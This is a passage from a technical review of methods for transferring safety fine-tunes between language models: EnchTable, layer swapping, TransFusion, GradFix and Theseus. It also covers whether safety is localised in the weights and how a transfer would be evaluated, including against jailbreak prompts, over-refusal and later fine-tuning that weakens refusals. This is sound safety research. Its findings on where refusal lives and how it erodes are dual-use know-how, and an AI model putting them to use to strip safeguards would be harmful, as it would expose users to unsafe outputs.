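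Adding EnchTable's safety vector without steps 3 and 4 did not make the code model safer, and it still gave unsafe answers 80.6% of the time. Its scores on ordinary coding problems did not change either, which suggests that the unscaled vector was too small to have much effect. In this case, the scaling may have helped mostly by making the vector larger.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the code model directly on 20,000 examples of human preferences between answers. This reduced unsafe answers to about 26% when they trained all the weights and to 53% with low-rank updates, while the version of EnchTable they tested against it reduced them to 4.6%. Training all the weights took five hours, and EnchTable took less than seven minutes. But the preference data were not specifically about refusing harmful requests, so direct training on refusals might have done much better.

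The paper presents EnchTable as a method for many architectures, but the method makes a new safety vector for each one. A vector made for Qwen2.5 reduced a coding model's rate of unsafe answers from 32.4% to 5.4%, and one made for Mistral reduced the rate from 64.8% to 15.0%. Neither test used the vector made for Llama. The method also needs a source model with safety training that can be removed. When Wu and colleagues made the vector from a base model without such training, the code model's unsafe rate was 72.7%, compared with 2.9% when they used the safety-trained version.

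Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, moved safety from English to Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in one of the other languages. They then combined the two copies:

1. Measure how much each copy changed each layer, relative to the size of the layer's original weights.
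2. Divide by the copy's total, which gives each layer's share of that copy's change.
3. Where the safety copy's share is clearly larger, take its layer. Where the language copy's share is clearly larger, take that one.
4. Average the two layers where the shares are nearly equal.

A variant makes this choice separately for attention and feed-forward blocks. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests in the four languages, according to the more accurate of the two automatic judges.

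| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Language copy | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| One model trained on both datasets | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| Automatic layer swapping | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Safety copy alone | 16.0 | 21.6 |

Layer swapping did better than either task arithmetic or training one model on both datasets. Average scores on three tests of general ability stayed close to the language copy's or improved slightly. For Qwen3, however, the result was barely safer than the starting model, so the swap mostly repaired the damage from language training. English safety training had done little to improve safety in the other languages.

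The Swahili results are particularly uncertain because the better judge agreed with human annotators on only 70% of 50 answers, compared with 86 to 100% in each of the other languages.

*SafeGene* (2026) extends the idea to a reusable adapter, a small set of additional weights. It extracts the adapter from the difference between a safe model and a deliberately degraded copy, then adjusts only one number per layer for each new target model. It too requires models with compatible architectures from the same family.

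### The same architecture, pretrained separately

Suppose a developer retrains a base model on better data and releases the result. The new model has the same layers, but old fine-tunes no longer fit it. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, tried to carry task vectors over by reordering them, without any data. Their method, TransFusion, extends the weight matching of Git Re-Basin to attention heads:

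1. Pair the heads of the two base models by comparing the singular values of their query, key and value matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, and reordering units doesn't change them.
2. Reorder the units within each pair of heads so that their weights match as closely as possible.
3. Match the feed-forward units as in Git Re-Basin, and repeat the whole procedure until it settles.
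4. Apply the resulting reordering to the task vector and add it to the new model.

The test models were two versions of CLIP, which can sort images into new classes using only the class names. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images | New model alone | With the vector unchanged | With TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
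| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Reordering turned a harmful update into a slightly helpful one and protected the model's other abilities. The unchanged satellite vector lowered accuracy on an unrelated image collection by 16 percentage points, while the reordered one lowered it by less than 0.1.

The gains are small compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning, which brought the old model above 95% on everything except textures. One likely reason is that TransFusion only reorders units, but Theus and colleagues had to rotate the residual stream to match transformers well.

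Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, took a different approach and left the units where they were. Their method, GradFix, removes the parts of the update that would hurt the new model:

1. For a few labelled examples of the task, compute the gradient of the new model's loss, which shows whether raising each weight would raise or lower the loss.
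2. For each weight, let the examples vote on whether it should go up or down.
3. Keep the entries of the old task vector that agree with the vote, and set the others to zero.
4. Scale what remains and add it to the new model.

With $g$ for the gradient, $\alpha$ for the scale and $m_i$ equal to 1 for the entries that remain and 0 for the others, the loss changes by approximately

$$-\alpha\sum_i m_i\,|g_i|\,|\tau_i|\ \le 0$$

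If the vote finds the right signs, a small enough step can't raise the loss. For example, if the task vector is $(0.3,-0.2,0.5)$ and the gradient is $(-1,-4,2)$, adding the full vector would raise the loss by about $-0.3+0.8+1.0=1.5$. Only the first entry has the right sign, and adding it alone would lower the loss by about $0.3$.

However, the masked update can lower the loss without reproducing the fine-tune. In the toy example, both of $B$'s output weights should rise to bring its output from 2 to 3, so the mask keeps the misplaced update $(0,1)$. Scaled by a third, this update gives the right output on $(3,1)$. But on $(1,3)$, the fine-tuned $A$ outputs 1, while $B$ outputs $-3+\tfrac43\approx-1.67$. More examples wouldn't change the mask, because $B$'s original output is never above the desired one.

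Rinaldi and colleagues tested GradFix on two CLIP models with one labelled example per class. The new model's accuracy averaged 54.5% over five tasks. Adding the old task vector unchanged gave an average of 54.8%, fine-tuning on the same few examples gave 59.9%, and GradFix gave 64.5%. Fine-tuning on all the data gave 94.7%.

It's unclear how much of this gain came from the old fine-tune. In one variant, Rinaldi and colleagues kept only the sizes of the old changes and took every sign from the new model's gradient. This variant reached 64.2% accuracy, almost the same as the normal method, so the new examples alone can determine whether each weight goes up or down. Shuffling the sizes among the weights would show whether the old task vector contributed anything specific to the task.

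GradFix also worked on language models, from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, with 50 examples per class. Average accuracy on five tasks about how two sentences relate was 43.5% for the target alone, 42.1% with the unchanged vector, 58.5% with GradFix and 89.4% after full fine-tuning. But Google trained FLAN-T5 from a T5 v1.1 checkpoint, so this does not test transfer between independently pretrained models.

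### Models of different sizes

When two models have different widths, their weight matrices have different shapes, and the old update can't even be added without padding it. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, therefore looked for an update with the same effect on activations. For one layer of $A$, let $a_i$ be the input activations at token $i$ and $o_j$ the layer's original output at token $j$. The change that the update makes at token $i$ is $\tau_Aa_i$. They describe the effect of the update by a table of inner products,

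$$G_{ij}=(\tau_A a_i)^\top o_j$$

and look for an update to $B$ that produces the same table. Many updates could do so if the sample of activations is small. Their method, Theseus, chooses one by assuming that a rotation relates the two models' activations:

1. Run the same inputs through both base models, and record the activations entering and leaving each linear layer.
2. Find the rotation $Q_{\text{in}}$ that brings $A$'s incoming activations closest to $B$'s, and the rotation $Q_{\text{out}}$ that does the same for the outgoing ones. Both have closed-form solutions.
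3. Transform the update and add it to $B$:

$$\tau_B=Q_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,Q_{\text{in}}^\top$$

Read from right to left, this formula converts $B$'s input to $A$'s coordinates, computes the change that fine-tuning made in $A$, and converts the result to $B$'s coordinates. In the toy example, $Q_{\text{in}}$ swaps the two hidden units and $Q_{\text{out}}$ is 1, so the formula gives the correct update $(1,0)$. If $B$ is wider than $A$, the rotations place $A$'s activations in a part of $B$'s space. If $B$ is narrower, part of the update is lost.

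Requiring the map to be a rotation was important. In a test with 32 images, Theseus, which has this requirement, raised the target's average accuracy from 58.8% to 64.6%, while an unrestricted solution to the matching problem lowered it to 42.4%. An unrestricted map can greatly amplify directions that the sample hardly covers, whereas a rotation preserves the length of every vector.

This test transferred updates for image tasks from one CLIP model to a wider one trained on a different dataset. Using 1,600 images for the alignment, Theseus raised the average score over eight tasks to 69.5%. Padding the original update with zeros gave 58.5%, slightly below the unmodified target. Direct fine-tuning gave 90.4%, so Theseus achieved about a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Random updates had almost no effect, even when Rinaldi and colleagues passed them through the fitted rotations,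 so the benefit came from the content of the task vector.

All three transport methods can also run on a pair with the same architecture. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight tasks for two CLIP models pretrained on different data.

| Update to the target | No examples | 1 example per class | 20 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | | |
| Unchanged task vector | 60.6 | | |
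| TransFusion | 61.5 | | |
| GradFix | | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Theseus | | 71.4 | 75.5 |

Direct fine-tuning on the full data reached 92.3%. Theseus did slightly better than GradFix and needed no gradients, although both used labelled validation images to choose the scale of the update. Theseus was much less sensitive to the scale, and its update worked nearly as well at its original size.

When the models differ in depth, their layers no longer correspond one to one, so the transfer needs another step. Rinaldi and colleagues inserted an extra layer after each of the smaller model's 12 layers, with weights averaged from its neighbours. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 8.5%, but the task vectors computed from the enlarged versions still raised the larger model's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%, compared with 94.6% for direct fine-tuning. It isn't clear why such a crude pairing of layers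 works.

For language, they moved task vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. They froze the updated model and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, using the same amount of data for every method. With 20 batches of examples, average accuracy on five sentence tasks was 57.9% without the transported update and 79.9% with it. With 100 batches, accuracy was 81.9% without it and 85.8% with it, compared with 87.9% for a fully fine-tuned T5-Large. Much of the advantage disappears once there are enough examples to train a good classifier.

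A transported update can also be a starting point for further training. In the image experiments, a target with the Theseus update took 50 training steps to reach the level that the unmodified target reached after 150. For safety, this may be the more realistic use, since further training could correct errors in the transfer.

### From ordinary tasks to safety

Wu and colleagues tested safety, as did Shin and Hwang, but only between models that share a base. Rinaldi and colleagues tested TransFusion, GradFix and Theseus across separate pretraining runs, but only on classification and, for Theseus, one summarisation task. None of these experiments moved a safety fine-tune between independently pretrained language models.

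The closest results involve single directions in the activations. For example, Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped refusal directions between two Qwen models. Both models had already learned to refuse, so the swap strengthened an existing behaviour. A safety fine-tune for a base model would have to supply much more.

A third of the possible improvement on ordinary tasks is encouraging, and useful for an image classifier, but it may be too little for safety training. Suppose a base model refuses 10% of harmful requests and direct safety training would raise this to 100%. With a third of that improvement, the model would refuse 40%, which no developer would consider safe. Refusal may not scale like classification accuracy, but only a direct test could show whether it does.

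Safety also requires more than most of these experiments tested, where the update only had to make a few known classes easier to separate. A chat model has to decide whether a request is harmful and then write a whole answer that follows from that decision. A transported update might preserve the first ability but damage the second.

Another difficulty is that these methods need data from the target task. GradFix needs labelled examples, and Theseus fits its rotations on inputs. For safety, the data would include harmful requests, and GradFix would also need suitable refusals. A developer who has such data could train the target on them directly, so a transfer has to improve on direct training, which can take fairly little data. In Shin and Hwang's experiments, 2,000 English examples lowered Llama's unsafe answers in English from 10.2% to 0.6% and Qwen's from 21.9% to 1.9%. These models already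 had some safety training, so a base model may need more examples.

Transferring a safety fine-tune is easier to justify when the original safety data are unavailable, or when the safety training was long and expensive. If the data are unavailable, a method like TransFusion has an advantage because it needs none, but it has produced the smallest gains.

### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

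If safety occupied its own part of the weights, we could move that part without changing the target model's other abilities. Several studies have found that some parts of a model matter more for refusal than others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into the matching base models. Across two pairs of models and four safety benchmarks, copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention weights.

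Other results suggest the middle layers are especially important. In Shin and Hwang's Llama experiments, safety training made its largest relative changes there, while language training changed the lowest and highest layers more. This contrast was less clear for Bengali and Swahili, and for Qwen3. The feed-forward version of EnchTable changed only the middle eight of Llama's 32 layers and still reduced the code model's unsafe answers to 1.9%. A version that changed only attention weights reduced them to 2.9%. Since changing either part was enough, neither is the only place where a safety change can work.

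Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for something more specific, a set of directions in the weights that serve safety and not general learning. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the change made by alignment or safety training and found its strongest directions, $U_k$. They then measured how much of another update $\Delta$ lies along these directions:

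$$\text{share}=\frac{\lVert U_kU_k^\top\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

The share is 1 if the update lies entirely within the candidate safety directions and 0 if it has no component along them. Updates from training on maths problems and on harmful answers had about the same share. Ponkshe and colleagues then kept only the part of each update along these directions. The maths update still improved maths, and by more than when they kept the part along random directions, while the harmful update made the models more harmful. This suggests that the directions influence learning in general.

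They also tried using the directions as a filter. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along the candidate directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the improvement in maths. Filtering individual layers didn't separate the two effects either.

Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces of updates from safety, harmful and maths training. The largest overlap was between maths and harmful training for aligned models, and between maths and safety training for models trained specifically on safe answers. Safety and harmful training didn't overlap most in either case, although they could in principle use the same subspace with opposite signs, since a subspace contains every direction together with its opposite.

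These results are compatible with the evidence from copied layers, because a layer can be sufficient to restore refusal and also serve many other purposes. Refusal could depend heavily on the middle feed-forward layers while sharing every direction it uses there with other behaviours. The evidence supports this weaker kind of localisation better than the idea of a removable safety component.

Ponkshe and colleagues' method considers only linear subspaces built from the strongest directions of an update, so it could miss a small safety component or one that depends on several layers acting together. They also found that activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap, but they tested only the directions of greatest variation. A refusal direction can strongly affect behaviour without being among those directions, so this result doesn't contradict the steering experiments.

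A transferred safety vector will therefore probably bring other changes with it. Moving only selected layers may help, but their effects don't simply add up. *Localizing Safety Alignment* copied safety-trained blocks one after another in six sequences, and in five of them an additional block sometimes reduced refusal. Copying some selections of blocks worked better than copying all the feed-forward weights. So a method that transfers some layers more accurately than others could have unexpected effects, even if every layer moved in the right direction.

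Another option is to transfer only the knowledge of where to train, not the update itself. *SafeEvo* (2026) restricts safety training to the parts of a base model that already take part in refusals. If different base models have comparable parts, a developer could locate them in the new model and train only those. This would still require new training, but the two models' weights would not need to correspond.

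### What a successful transfer would have to show

The transferred fine-tune would first have to make the target refuse harmful requests not used in the transfer, including requests in other languages and prompts designed to get around safety training. EnchTable did fairly well on such prompts, often better than the official safety-trained model. But in the hardest cases, its models still gave unsafe answers to 25–45% of requests.

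A model that refuses everything would also pass this test, so the target must still answer harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the transfer makes the model refuse an additional 2% of harmless requests, it wrongly refuses about 20 more requests for every harmful one it receives. Wu and colleagues measured performance on code, maths and medical questions, and Shin and Hwang measured general knowledge, reading and maths. A model could do well on all of these and still refuse a harmless question about medicines or computer security because of its wording.

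*LLM-VA* (2026) changes the weights of a single model to address two errors together, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. It links a direction that represents whether a request is harmless to one that represents whether the model will answer, so that harmless requests push the model towards answering and harmful ones push it away. Reducing both errors is a better goal for a transfer than raising the refusal rate, because a model can refuse more often by becoming more cautious about everything.

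The target should also keep its other abilities. If it doesn't, its safety scores are hard to interpret. When Wu and colleagues applied three rival methods to a Qwen2.5 coding model, it could no longer solve any of the coding problems and often produced repeated symbols or nonsense. The automatic judge still rated 55 to 76% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe. A less strict judge might have rated the same nonsense as safe. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would reveal that they were nonsense.

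Finally, the safety training should survive later changes to the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Wu and colleagues added their safety vector after the target had learned its special task, so their main experiments don't show how long the effect would last. A fair test would be to fine-tune two copies of the target on the same ordinary data, one with the transferred safety update and one with direct safety training, and then measure both kinds of refusal error again. If the copy with the transferred update lost its refusals much faster, the transfer would have reproduced the behaviour but left it less durable than direct training does.
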